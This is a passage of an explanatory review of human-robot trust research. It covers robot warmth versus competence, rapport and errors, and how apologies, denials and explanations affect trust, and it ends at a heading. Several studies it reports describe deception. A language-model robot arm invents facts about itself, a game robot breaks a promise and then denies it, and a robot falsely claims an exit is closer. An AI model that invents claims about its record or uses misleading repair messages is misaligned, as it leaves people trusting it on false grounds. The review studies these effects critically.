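| Robot | Observed trust | If only warmth matters | If only usefulness matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, more useful | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Warm, less useful | Not tested | 67 | 39 |
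| Neutral, more useful | Not tested | 39 | 67 |
| Neutral, less useful | 39 | 39 | 39 |

The truth is probably somewhere between the two. To find out where, researchers would have to build four robots, one for each combination of warm or neutral tone and more or less useful hints, and assign people to them at random. The warm and neutral versions would give the same hints at the same moments, and the more and less useful versions would differ only in the quality of their hints. Participants would then estimate how many of the next ten hints would be correct.

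Warmth may make a robot more useful, which complicates any test of its effect on trust. People who feel encouraged might ask more questions and so get more information from the same robot. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the number of hints; otherwise, they need to record how much help each person received. Both versions are worth running, because some extra trust is justified if a robot's warmth leads people to ask better questions.

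### Changing the tone and keeping the content

Researchers can isolate the effect of warmth by having a robot convey the same information in two tones. Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) did this in *What's on your mind?* with 40 people and a social robot called Navel, which introduced itself as a research assistant studying a deck of fortune-telling cards. In each of three rounds, participants told Navel about a personal concern and drew a card, and Navel interpreted the card's symbols. A language model tailored some of Navel's replies. The warm version of Navel said "Thank you for being my research buddy!" while the distant one said "Thank you for your participation."

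The researchers measured affective trust, the belief that the robot cares, and cognitive trust, the belief that it is competent and reliable. Affective trust averaged 5.07 with the warm robot and 4.36 with the distant one (p = 0.009). Cognitive trust averaged 4.63 and 4.30 (p = 0.087). Only the difference in affective trust is statistically significant, although Ning and colleagues write in their abstract that social cues enhance both kinds. The data on cognitive trust are compatible with no effect and with one of about 0.7 points.

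Participants' explanations fit this pattern. They mostly mentioned what Navel had said, such as whether its advice was vague, when they discussed its competence, but mentioned its supportive manner when they discussed affective trust. The warm robot also made people more certain of their affective trust ratings, although they had no more evidence than the other group about whether a robot can care.

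The separation was imperfect because the warm Navel also showed that it could remember a conversation. It called people by name and referred back to topics from earlier rounds, while the distant one did neither. Part of any rise in cognitive trust could have been a response to that ability. There is also no correct way to read a fortune-telling card, so nobody can say how much cognitive trust Navel deserved.

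### Varying warmth and ability separately

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied warmth and competence, though in chatbots instead of robots. They instructed a language model to show one of three levels of each quality, and 58 people tried all nine combinations. Raising competence from the lowest to the highest level increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. Doing the same with warmth increased it by 0.6 points, nearly all from the first step up. Warmth made the chatbot seem considerably more human, while competence had no significant effect on that.

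Warmth increased trust in an incompetent chatbot about as much as in a competent one, so it did not help people judge which to rely on. But competence affected trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, so people still noticed when a warm chatbot was incompetent.

The researchers also tested two kinds of empathy separately with another 57 people. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed more understanding of users' feelings, but did not change significantly when it put more emphasis on sharing them. This may be because understanding a person correctly takes skill that could help with other tasks, whereas any chatbot can say it shares a feeling.

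*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger effect of friendly behaviour with a physical robot. Eighty students took turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code. The dog found either the right cubes or mostly useless ones. Independently of how useful its finds were, it either kept its distance while the student searched, or followed them around, dancing when they found a useful cube and hanging its head when they didn't. The dog never spoke, and a hidden operator controlled it.

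The student and the dog then moved on to a different task, nine visual logic puzzles. Before the student answered each puzzle, the dog stood beside the answer it recommended. Its recommendations were the same in all four groups, and five of the nine were wrong. The researchers counted how often students chose the same wrong answer as the dog.

Students who had searched with an inattentive, incompetent dog followed its wrong advice on the logic puzzles less often than the other three groups did. Those whose dog had been attentive but incompetent followed the wrong advice about as often as those whose dog had searched well. Ratings of cognitive trust showed the same pattern more strongly. The ratings are also firmer evidence than the puzzle results, because each group had only about 20 people and the key comparison for the puzzles was borderline (p = 0.05).

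Attentiveness therefore reduced what Lee and See call resolution. People trusted the good searcher more than the bad one when the dogs were not attentive, but trusted both about equally when they were, even though students did rate the incompetent dogs as less competent. People also had little good reason to trust the good searcher on the logic puzzles, because finding cubes is poor evidence of abstract reasoning.

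In interviews, some students treated the robot dog's attention as a sign of ability. One said, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is." A hidden operator was doing the sensing, but the student's inference was reasonable given what they could see, since a machine would need to perceive a lot to follow a person across rough ground and react correctly to their discoveries. If the dog had done this by itself, it might have deserved some of the extra trust, but not on logic puzzles.

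The chatbot and dog studies may have produced different results because they presented the machines differently. Kadambi and colleagues' participants tried good and bad versions of the chatbot in one session, so poor answers stood out. Manor and colleagues' students met only one dog and had no other to compare it with, which is closer to the situation of someone with a new robot teammate. The researchers had also told the students that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes, which may have made its failures easier to excuse.

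### Unwanted conversations and invented facts

Some participants who chatted with Pineda and colleagues' robot arm felt that they had to answer it. One wanted to finish the task but kept talking anyway, and could not explain afterwards why they hadn't just demanded the next pipe. Another felt bad about cutting off the conversation when the work was done. Others said that the arm asked questions too often. The high response rate therefore partly reflects politeness. A person who feels rude ignoring a robot's questions may also feel rude checking its work, though the researchers did not test this.

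The arm also made things up. The researchers had given its language model some fun facts about the robot and told it to generate more. When a participant asked whether it was the robot they often saw near a certain archway, the arm said it probably was and that it was often around there, though it had no information about the location. Another participant mentioned losing some holiday photos, and the arm said it was sorry and that memories were what counted. The participant thought this was "really intelligent".

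Having a robot talk about itself may not reliably increase trust. Meywirth (2026) tested a text-based health coach that ran on a language model in *The Role Of Self-Referential Social Cues and Small Talk*. When the coach referred to itself in a social way, people found it more humanlike, and those who found it more humanlike trusted it more. But combining such remarks with small talk could have adverse effects, possibly because the coach then seemed uncomfortably close to human.

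An invented story about an archway does little harm. But a language model that fills gaps in this way could also generate invented claims about the robot's record, such as that it has done a job hundreds of times or rarely drops anything. A new teammate would want to know about that record. Pineda and colleagues recommend warning participants about possible deception, or at least correcting false statements in a debriefing. Factory workers don't get a debriefing, so designers would have to limit what a robot says about its own record to facts its software can look up.

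## Does rapport protect trust when the robot makes mistakes?

Researchers have made two opposite predictions about what happens when a robot that people get along with makes a mistake. One is that goodwill limits the loss of trust, which is the idea behind relationship equity. The other is that friendliness raises expectations, so the same mistake disappoints people more and they lose more trust in the robot.

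Older research offers some support for both. In 2016, de Visser and colleagues reported three experiments in which people took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human while the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike, particularly under greater uncertainty. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* describes a similar finding that consumers saw humanlike chatbots as more honest and were more willing to forgive them for a failure. On the other side, *Culture, Errors, and Rapport-building Dialogue in Social Agents* (Lucas, Boberg and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which people rated an automated diagnostic aid that dropped from 100% to 80% reliable below one that had been 80% reliable from the start.

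When rapport protects trust after a robot's mistakes, it helps the robot's reputation but doesn't necessarily help the person. The robot's advice in the 2016 experiments did get worse, so people whose trust stayed high were coming to trust it too much, unless they had trusted it too little to begin with.

Speech alone may also protect trust in a robot that makes mistakes. *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) reports two online experiments in which 227 people watched videos of a humanoid robot that behaved either normally or faultily, and either spoke or stayed silent. Faulty behaviour reduced trust in the silent robot, but speech prevented almost all of this loss. However, people watching a video have nothing at stake, and the speaking robot showed an ability that the silent one didn't, which could explain some of the difference in trust.

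How far trust falls after a mistake is different from where it ends up. The made-up figures below compare the result for a robot that doesn't chat with three possible results for one that does.

| | Trust before the errors | Trust after the errors | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friendly talk | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Friendly talk cushions the errors | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Friendly talk only raises the starting point | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
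| Friendly talk backfires | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

If friendly talk only raises people's initial trust, mistakes will reduce their trust in a chatty robot more than in a quiet one, but they will end up trusting both equally. The talk backfires only if they end up trusting the chatty robot less than they would have trusted a quiet one.

In Guo and Yang's running count of successes and failures, a pleasant conversation can't backfire. If it counts as a few extra successes, trust always ends up higher than it would have without the conversation, given the same failures. For the conversation to backfire, people have to judge the errors against what came just before them. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, and it is why lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water.

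### An ice-breaker between two tasks

In *Getting to Know Each Other* (2018), Lucas's group tested both predictions with a small humanoid NAO robot. Participants imagined they had crashed on the Moon and ranked ten items by their importance for survival. They discussed the ranking with the robot, which argued for its own fixed order, and then ranked the items again. Later they did the same with ten works of art in a burning museum. The researchers measured influence by how far people's rankings moved towards the robot's.

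Between the two tasks, some participants had an ice-breaker conversation with the robot, which asked about topics such as music and holidays and told stories of its own. A separate voice asked the others the same questions but didn't respond to their answers. The robot made conversational errors in the first task, in the second task or in neither.

The robot made these errors in about one in three of its utterances, according to *The Niki and Julie Corpus*, a catalogue of the group's recordings by Artstein, Boberg and colleagues. It ignored people, asked them to repeat themselves or answered the wrong question. For example, when one participant asked which item the robot had ranked third, it replied that it had ranked the oxygen first. A hidden operator in the next room produced these errors by pressing buttons.

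Errors reduced the robot's influence in the second task but not in the first. The effect of the ice-breaker depended on when the errors happened. When it followed early errors, it helped the robot recover and even increased its later influence. But errors that came after the ice-breaker did more damage than errors without one. The researchers concluded that social dialogue makes the timing of errors matter more. A good conversation extends the period in which the robot performs well, so later errors stand out more.

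In *The Role of Social Dialogue and Errors in Robots* (2017), an earlier report on late errors, the researchers had predicted that the ice-breaker would soften the damage, but they found that if anything it made things worse. The contrast explanation came after this result, so it still needs its own test.

The groups were also small, with 24 to 27 people each. Artstein and colleagues list the participants who saw early errors as a separate experiment, and they assigned people at random only within each experiment. Among participants who saw early errors, it is therefore fair to compare those who had an ice-breaker with those who did not. The comparison between early and late errors is weaker because it seems to combine people from two experiments.

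#### Friendliness or good performance

The contrast account, in which a long run of good performance makes later errors stand out, doesn't require friendliness. If it is right, a second flawless ranking task should make later errors as damaging to trust as a chat about holidays does. An experiment could compare the two using conversations of equal length. If only the chat made later errors more damaging, people would be reacting to the robot's friendliness and not just to a longer period without errors.

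Some evidence suggests that contrast can occur without a friendly conversation. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people who had just seen a mild failure lost more trust after the next failure than people who had just seen a severe one. Ratings of the robot's intelligence showed little sign of this pattern. The researchers' explanation is that after a mild failure people expect the robot to stay fairly stable, and a severe failure then violates that expectation. But people who have just seen a severe failure may also have less trust left to lose, so their trust would fall less even without a contrast effect.

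The ice-breaker's benefit after early errors may also have come from evidence that the robot could now hear people. After repeatedly mishearing them, it held a normal conversation with them. People who answered the questions from a separate voice didn't get this evidence that the fault was gone, so their trust may have recovered less regardless of how they felt about the robot.

### The same experiment in Japan

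Lucas and colleagues then repeated the late-error experiment in Japan and compared the results with those of the American participants from their earlier study, analysing 198 people in total. Because they reused the American data, those data don't confirm the original backfire.

Errors reduced the robot's gain in influence only after an ice-breaker among Americans, and only without one among Japanese participants. Lucas and colleagues suggest that people in Japan, which they describe as a more interdependent culture, may expect partners to build a relationship before starting work. A robot that sat silent while another voice asked the personal questions might have violated that expectation. For the Americans, the errors may have violated a different expectation, that a robot which had worked well for so long would keep working.

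These explanations are plausible, but the researchers use violated expectations to explain why the ice-breaker hurt in one country and helped in the other, and they could have explained the reverse pattern in much the same way. To test this explanation, they would need to measure what people expected before the errors began.

#### How much weight the difference can bear

The evidence for a cultural difference is a three-way interaction, which tests whether the ice-breaker's effect on the damage done by errors differed between countries. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), but that threshold is arbitrary, and a result of 0.049 would have been hardly more convincing. The bigger problem is that we can learn little from the experiment about the size of the difference.

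Given eight groups of about 25 people, the published test statistic implies a difference between the countries of roughly 1.1 standard deviations. An approximate 95% interval runs from just below zero to 2.2, so the true difference could be zero or larger than almost any effect in this field. Lucas and colleagues also describe culture as an exploratory factor, and exploratory results near the threshold for statistical significance often fail to replicate. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it is too uncertain to justify making robots chattier in Japan than in the United States.

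The researchers also recruited the two samples differently, finding the Americans through the classified-advertisement site Craigslist and the Japanese participants through a professional recruiting service. Before any errors or ice-breaker, the Japanese participants already felt less rapport with the robot and shifted their own rankings less towards the robot's. Lucas and colleagues suggest that robots may be less of a novelty in Japan, or that persuasion means something different there.

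Findings about national attitudes to robots don't predict how someone will react when a robot makes small talk and then stops making sense. *Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024) compared people operating robots remotely in Britain and Japan, and the Japanese participants gave more trusting answers to several questions about how nervous robots made them. Yet earlier research that Lucas and colleagues cite found that Japanese people had less positive attitudes than Americans towards the robot dog Aibo.

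#### Did the ice-breaker build rapport?

Participants rated their rapport with the robot after each ranking task. Errors reduced it (p < 0.001), but the ice-breaker had no significant effect on how rapport changed between the tasks, alone or in combination with errors or culture. The experiment therefore shows what may happen after a friendly conversation, but not after people have come to feel closer to a robot. The researchers didn't ask about rapport straight after the ice-breaker, so it may have risen and then faded during the second task.

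The strongest evidence that small talk builds rapport comes from Pineda and colleagues, whose pipe-fetching robot arm made no planned errors. They left whether rapport makes people more tolerant of a robot's errors to future research. A proper test of the prediction that rapport protects trust would have to raise rapport and then make the robot fail in the same experiment. Even that would test only goodwill built over a few minutes, not over months of working together.

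### An expressive robot that began to fail

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied this problem by varying a robot's manner. Fifty men each talked face to face with Pepper, a humanoid robot, for about two and a half hours. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and gave brief responses such as "uh-huh". For the other half, it delivered the same scripted material without moving. A hidden operator controlled both versions.

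Everyone had two error-free interactions with Pepper and then a third in which it made errors. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each interaction had three parts:

- Pepper and the participant chatted for four minutes about a subject such as travel, food or superpowers.
- The participant chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one they had not chosen.
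- The participant ranked five paintings by preference, listened to Pepper's criticism and could then change the ranking.

In the third interaction, Pepper interrupted people, made irrelevant remarks, asked them to repeat themselves and defended its choices with illogical reasons. Both versions of Pepper made small talk, so the experiment tests whether gestures and other signs of attention protect trust, but can't show whether small talk does.

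The researchers recorded blood oxygen at the front of the brain with fNIRS, the light-based method described earlier. They also measured the hormone oxytocin in three saliva samples and asked people about trust and rapport after each interaction. They used video to count how often people changed a decision to match Pepper's advice.

Reported trust fell sharply with both versions. Pepper's influence score dropped from 0.25 to 0.10 once the errors began, according to *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* on the trade site humanoid.guide. Expressiveness did not make up for poor performance, which fits Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis.

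#### A chain from brain to behaviour

The two versions differed more clearly in the brain activity and oxytocin levels that accompanied the loss of trust. When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity rose in two regions at the front of the brain, one that helps monitor uncertainty and broken norms and one that helps people work out what others intend. In exploratory analyses, participants whose activity in these two regions was more closely linked had higher oxytocin. Those with higher oxytocin trusted Pepper less, and those who trusted it less followed its advice less. The researchers did not find this chain of associations with the motionless version.

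Oxytocin's association with lower trust is surprising because many people know it as the "love hormone". Topoglu and colleagues suggest that it makes people more alert to a partner who breaks social rules. They think people treated the motionless robot's errors as technical faults and the expressive robot's errors as bad behaviour.

The chain is weaker evidence than it appears. With about 25 people in each group, a correlation of 0.40 would be statistically significant but one of 0.35 would not, so the link could be significant in only one group even if the two correlations were nearly equal. Showing that expressiveness changed the link would require comparing the two correlations directly, and with groups this small, that test could detect only a large difference.

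The order of cause and effect is also uncertain. People rated their trust at the end of each interaction, after accepting or rejecting Pepper's advice, so rejecting it could have lowered their ratings. The errors came in the last interaction, so oxytocin might have risen partly because people had spent two hours in a laboratory. Topoglu and colleagues checked for such problems with further analyses that used a counterbalanced order and separated the measurements better in time. They describe the support from these analyses as small but in the same direction.

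Brain activity is also hard to interpret without knowing the task. Topoglu's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, reports the same experiment along with others on teamwork. In short collaborative mental tasks, activity at the front of the brain was higher when the robot worked well. A similar signal can therefore accompany either suspicion or concentration.

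### Did people lose more trust in the expressive robot?

Published descriptions of the Pepper experiment differ on how expressiveness affected trust after errors. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, trust declined "faster and more dramatically" with the expressive version. But four of the researchers report in Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues' (2026) *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that, despite the headline, errors damaged trust and influence with both versions, and expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors.

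The scientific paper's abstract falls between the two. It says expressiveness amplifies the effects of errors, but the evidence it gives is stronger brain activity and a closer link between brain and hormone responses. It concludes that expressive design "can make robot errors disproportionately damaging to trust". According to Drexel University's account, trust fell for both versions, but only trust in the expressive robot carried through to what people did.

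None of these accounts gives a figure for how much more trust the expressive robot lost. The word "faster" is particularly hard to justify. People rated their trust only after each interaction, and Pepper made errors in only one, so the single rating after the errors can't show how quickly trust fell. There is good evidence that expressiveness changed what accompanied the loss of trust. The expressive robot may also have lost more trust, but this is unproven, and an experiment with 25 people per group would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation more often than it would detect it.

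In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 when a robot made a delivery and looked glad about it, then fell to 57.0 after a failure. The 19.5-point fall was much larger than the gain, but it doesn't show that the robot's expressiveness was to blame, because trust in a less expressive robot might have fallen just as much. Participants' outlook also mattered, as optimistic people tended to accept a single error as a normal part of working with robots, while pessimistic people wanted to see the robot correct it.

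### When a steep fall is the right response

A steep fall in trust may be the right response to a robot's mistakes, though several of these researchers describe it as a drawback of making robots sociable. Suppose a robot handles 30 exchanges perfectly and then gets five of the next ten wrong. It has been right 87.5% of the time overall but only 50% of the time recently. If something has broken, a person whose trust falls to 50% is well calibrated, while one whose goodwill keeps it at 87.5% overtrusts the robot by 37.5 percentage points. If the room was just noisy for a few minutes, the trust of the person with more goodwill will soon be more accurate.

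A long run of good performance can justify a sharper reaction to later errors. Someone who has seen a robot make occasional errors from the start can attribute a new one to its usual unreliability. If a robot works perfectly for an hour and then fails repeatedly, the failures are unlikely to be chance, and it makes sense to stop relying on the robot until somebody has checked it. Some of what Lucas and colleagues call a contrast effect could be this reasonable suspicion.

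Whether people should have ignored the robots' advice also depends on what went wrong. The NAO robot had the same arguments for its rankings whether or not it misheard people, and mishearing a question has little bearing on whether oxygen matters on the Moon. People who discounted those arguments may have trusted one ability less because of a fault in another. Pepper's errors included giving illogical reasons for its choices, which was directly relevant to whether people should follow its advice. But even before the errors, Pepper argued for an option the person hadn't chosen, regardless of its merits, and a ranking of paintings by preference has no right answer. The Pepper study can therefore show that the robot's influence fell, but not that it was at the right level beforehand.

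The expressive version of Pepper made the same kinds of errors as the other version, so people had no reason to think it was worse at choosing survival equipment. But a robot that nods while someone is speaking appears to have understood them. If it then makes an irrelevant remark, the person also learns that its nods are unreliable. It would be sensible to stop taking the nods as a sign of understanding, but there would be less reason to feel insulted, since a hidden operator was following a script and the robot had no intention of being rude.

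All these experiments also made errors unusually easy to notice. The robots worked almost perfectly until an operator made them fail repeatedly. Robots that run on their own usually make scattered mistakes, so people see less of a contrast and have more chance to learn how reliable the robot normally is. The Pepper study included only young men, and participants in both laboratories had a single session with the robot and nothing real at stake.

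In an experiment in Topoglu's dissertation, people worked with a robot over four consecutive days. Those who started with an error-prone robot reported more rapport and friendlier behaviour when they switched to a reliable one. This resembles the recovery after early errors in *Getting to Know Each Other*, though people may have preferred the second robot just because it worked. Four days is also short compared with the months factory operators spend beside a robot.

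## Can a robot regain trust by what it says?

After a robot fails, what it says may also affect how much a person trusts it, whatever rapport they had before. Trust repair means words or actions meant to restore trust after a failure. Researchers took most of the verbal strategies from studies of how people regain each other's trust. The table shows what a robot might say after handing its teammate the wrong part.

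| Strategy | Example | Why it might restore trust |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of regret | "I'm sorry." | It suggests that the robot cares about the harm |
| Apology | "I'm sorry. That was my fault." | It accepts the blame, which suggests an intention to do better |
| Explanation | "I misread the label." | It makes the failure understandable, so people don't expect failures everywhere |
| Promise | "I'll get it right next time." | It tells people to expect better work |
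| Denial | "Someone put that part in the wrong bin." | It puts the blame elsewhere, so the failure doesn't count against the robot |

Early results on these strategies conflicted. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it didn't. Their 2025 meta-analysis combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, and compared repair with no repair. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that repair had a statistically significant but small effect, and that apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful."

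A small average effect can hide larger effects in particular situations. It also measures only how much trust people regained, and some of the robots may not have deserved that trust.

### Accidents and broken promises

Among people, the best way to regain trust seems to depend on what went wrong. In a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people judged a job candidate accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. They trusted the candidate more after an apology than after a denial if the alleged cause was ignorance of the tax code, but the reverse was true if it was deliberate cheating. The usual explanation is that one slip is weak evidence of incompetence, while one dishonest act is strong evidence that someone lacks integrity. Admitting ignorance therefore does little damage to trust, but admitting to cheating confirms that the person was dishonest.

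Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, tested whether a robot can regain trust by what it says. In their study, 82 people played a ten-round shooting game against a small humanoid robot. The robot promised not to immobilise their spaceship, then did so in round three. It either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which suggested incompetence, or celebrated, which suggested a lack of integrity. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. In the next round, participants could immobilise the robot in return, although another option usually earned them more points.

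| Robot's reaction | Share who retaliated after an apology | Share who retaliated after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| "I hit the wrong button!" | 14% | 29% |
| Celebrated | 30% | 60% |

Participants retaliated most when the robot denied a deliberate act, the opposite of what we would predict from the tax experiment. Their ratings after the game were closer to that experiment's results. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 3.54 when the robot apologised for an accident, 2.73 when it denied one and 2.88 when it apologised after celebrating. Trust was slightly, but not significantly, higher than 2.88 when the robot celebrated and then denied everything. Participants may have retaliated in anger and judged the robot more calmly later. The difference in retaliation between the accidental and deliberate versions had also disappeared by their second opportunity to retaliate.

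Every participant heard either an apology or a denial, so the experiment can't show whether apologising works better than saying nothing. It does show that trust repair can mislead people. The researchers programmed all four versions of the robot to break the same promise in the same round, so all four deserved equal trust, but people most trusted the version that presented this planned act as an accident. Sebo and colleagues warn that such deception could give people false beliefs about a robot's abilities and intentions.

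Admitting a deliberate choice restores less trust than admitting an error. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robot partner led people into a hazard and then explained why. When the partner said it had failed to detect the threat, people regained trust in its ability, benevolence and integrity. When it said it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk, they regained trust only in its ability. This seems reasonable, because a partner that knowingly risks someone's safety may do so again.

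The evidence on denial is mixed. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. But *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denial helped repair trust in a game, as did promises and justifications. A denial can also be true. If someone else put a part in the wrong bin, for example, the robot's teammate should know.

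### Regret and explanation

Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues tested regret and explanation separately in *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021). Sixty-six people, mostly students, crossed hostile territory in a video game with a virtual robot that a hidden operator controlled. The robot first gave a correct warning, then said it detected no enemies shortly before one attacked. Afterwards it admitted to everyone that its advice had been wrong. It also told some people that it was really sorry, others that an enemy carrying an ally's weapon had confused it, and others both.

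Average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 on a seven-point scale after the attack, then recovered to 4.44. The recovery was clearest among people who heard both an expression of regret and an explanation. Among those who heard only regret, it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and those who heard no regret showed no significant recovery.

However, the groups that later heard regret had lost more trust before the robot said anything, so they had more to regain. People who heard both messages still finished with less trust than those who heard neither. Neither regret nor explanation had a significant effect on how likely participants said they were to follow the robot's next advice. The apology may therefore have improved people's opinion of the robot without making them more willing to rely on it.

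Some participants said the explanation made them suspicious, because it showed that the robot was working at the limit of its abilities. This suspicion is useful because another enemy might carry an ally's weapon, and people who know that this confuses the robot can be more careful.

An explanation may also need time to work. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people fight fires in a computer game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds. It told half of the participants only that it was busy, and told the other half that it first had to help someone evacuate. Trust on a ten-point scale fell from about 8 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end, trust had returned to 7.89 in the group that got the explanation, but only to 6.21 in the other.

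On a longer questionnaire, Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, trust fell by 5.8 points out of 100 with the explanation and by 6.4 without it. The researchers emphasise that only the second fall was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. Some fires required the robot's help, so the game couldn't show whether people who trusted the robot more chose to rely on it more. The extra trust was probably justified, though, since the robot really was helping someone and came back soon afterwards.

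### When the robot apologises

The clearest effects on behaviour come from simulated evacuations. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, analysed data from 319 people who followed a robot through a virtual office to a meeting room. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit. Of the people it had led directly to the meeting room, 71% followed it to the exit, compared with 24% of those it had led by a roundabout route.

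After taking people on a roundabout route, the robot apologised or promised to do better, either on reaching the meeting room or during the emergency. Only the later messages significantly increased the share of people who followed it. *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) reports that in this experiment 79% followed the robot after late messages and 40% after early ones. Nayyar and Wagner found a similar gap with new participants, 70% against 23%. When they removed the emergency, the difference was not significant (50% against 42%).

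Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise to do better "this time" is more convincing than one about a next time that may never come. But both experiments excluded people who couldn't remember the robot's message (234 of the 558 participants in the second), which probably exaggerated the effect. Someone who never looked at the robot during the emergency would have missed a late message and been unlikely to follow the robot, so excluding such people raises the share who followed.

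Late messages can also work when they are false. In the first experiment, people followed the robot more often when it told them "This exit is closer," although that exit was about as far away as the marked one. Nobody checked the claim, and a message just before a decision leaves people little time to do so. For calibration, whether people get the information may matter more than when they get it. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, concluded that telling people about a failure was important for appropriate trust regardless of timing.

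### Repeated failures

In Esterwood and Robert's 2023 experiment, *Three Strikes and You are Out!*, a robot made three mistakes and tried to repair trust after each one. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), none of the robot's apologies, denials, explanations or promises fully restored trust. Webb and colleagues point out that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover. But full recovery might have been unwarranted, because people have good reason to doubt the apologies of a robot that keeps failing. Esterwood advises that robots should master a new task before they try to repair trust.

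Promises are especially risky. In the online study *Robot Broken Promise?*, people lost more trust when a robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it had only apologised. This makes sense because the second failure is evidence that the robot is unreliable both at its task and at keeping promises.

Researchers know little about how long repaired trust lasts, because most of these experiments took place in a single session. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, participants rated their trust after an apology and again after a short reflection, so the results don't show how they would feel the next day. Those aged 18 to 24 quickly lost the trust they had regained, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it. Willingness to give the robot another try fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two.

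### A lasting fault or a one-off

Suppose a robot that reads labels and sorts parts is normally right 90% of the time, and its human teammate is right 80% of the time working alone. After the robot makes several mistakes, the person's trust in it falls to 70%, so the person takes over the sorting. The robot then apologises, and the person's trust returns to 90%.

Whether an apology helps depends on why the robot failed. If its camera lens is scratched, the robot will be right only 60% of the time until someone replaces the lens. If sunlight dazzled the camera for a minute, the robot is already back to being right 90% of the time.

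| | Scratched lens | Sunlight, now gone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's real success rate from now on | 60% | 90% |
| Trust before the apology | 70%, or 10 points too high | 70%, or 20 points too low |
| Trust after the apology | 90%, or 30 points too high | 90%, which is correct |
| Parts sorted correctly without the apology | 80% | 80% |
| Parts sorted correctly after the apology | 60% | 90% |
| Parts sorted correctly if the person knows the cause | 80% | 90% |

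When a lasting fault caused the robot's error, the apology leads to serious overtrust and more mistakes. When the error was a one-off, the same apology corrects undertrust and improves the team's performance. If the two causes are equally likely, the average calibration error is 15 points with or without the apology, but the apology lowers the team's average success rate from 80% to 75%.

More generally, let q be the share of failures that are one-offs. A team that always accepts the apology sorts 60 + 30q per cent of the parts correctly, which beats the person's own 80 per cent only if q is greater than two thirds. A team that knows the cause of each failure sorts 80 + 10q per cent correctly, which is never worse than ignoring every apology or accepting every one.

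#### What the message has to contain

A robot has to give one message for a scratched lens and another for a camera dazzled by bright light if it is to be right in both cases. "I'm sorry, I'll do better" fails because the robot could say it equally well in either case.

Naming the cause of a failure, such as a scratched lens, helps, but the teammate may not know whether the lens has since been replaced or how a scratch affects the robot's work. The robot therefore also has to say what has changed since the failure, if anything, and whether the failure is likely to recur, and on which tasks. Stating the cause and the change gives the person something to check, unlike a bare promise that it won't happen again.

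The robot with the scratched lens might say, "I misread that label because my lens is scratched. Nobody has replaced it yet, so I'll probably misread more small labels." The other might say, "Sunlight dazzled my camera. The door is shut now, so I should read the next labels normally." Researchers have written at least one message with all three parts. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot said that a smudged camera had caused a wrong delivery, that a staff member had cleaned the lens, and that the mistake wouldn't happen again.

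A robot that explains only the cause of a failure can leave out the most important information, which is whether it will fail the same way again. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people solved puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times. Eighteen of them saw the same fault each time. After a failed grasp, the best-informed version of the robot apologised and said that it hadn't fully closed its gripper. This was accurate but didn't warn people that the gripper would fail again.

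People in that experiment trusted the robot more when it acknowledged a failed grasp or a misplaced piece than when it carried on as if nothing had happened. But they trusted it about as much when it said only that something might have gone wrong as when it named the fault and corrected it. A robot that doesn't know why it failed may therefore lose little trust by admitting that. Designers who judge messages only by how much trust they restore would also see little reason to include a diagnosis.

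If the robot can't identify the cause, its teammate can check the next few results. Suppose the lens and the sunlight are equally likely at first. A robot that is right 90% of the time is 1.5 times as likely to give a correct result as one that is right 60% of the time, so two correct results raise the chance that the fault has gone to about 69%. That is just enough to make relying on the robot worthwhile. One more mistake would cut the odds that the fault has gone to a quarter of what they were.

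#### Saying "I can" and "I cannot"

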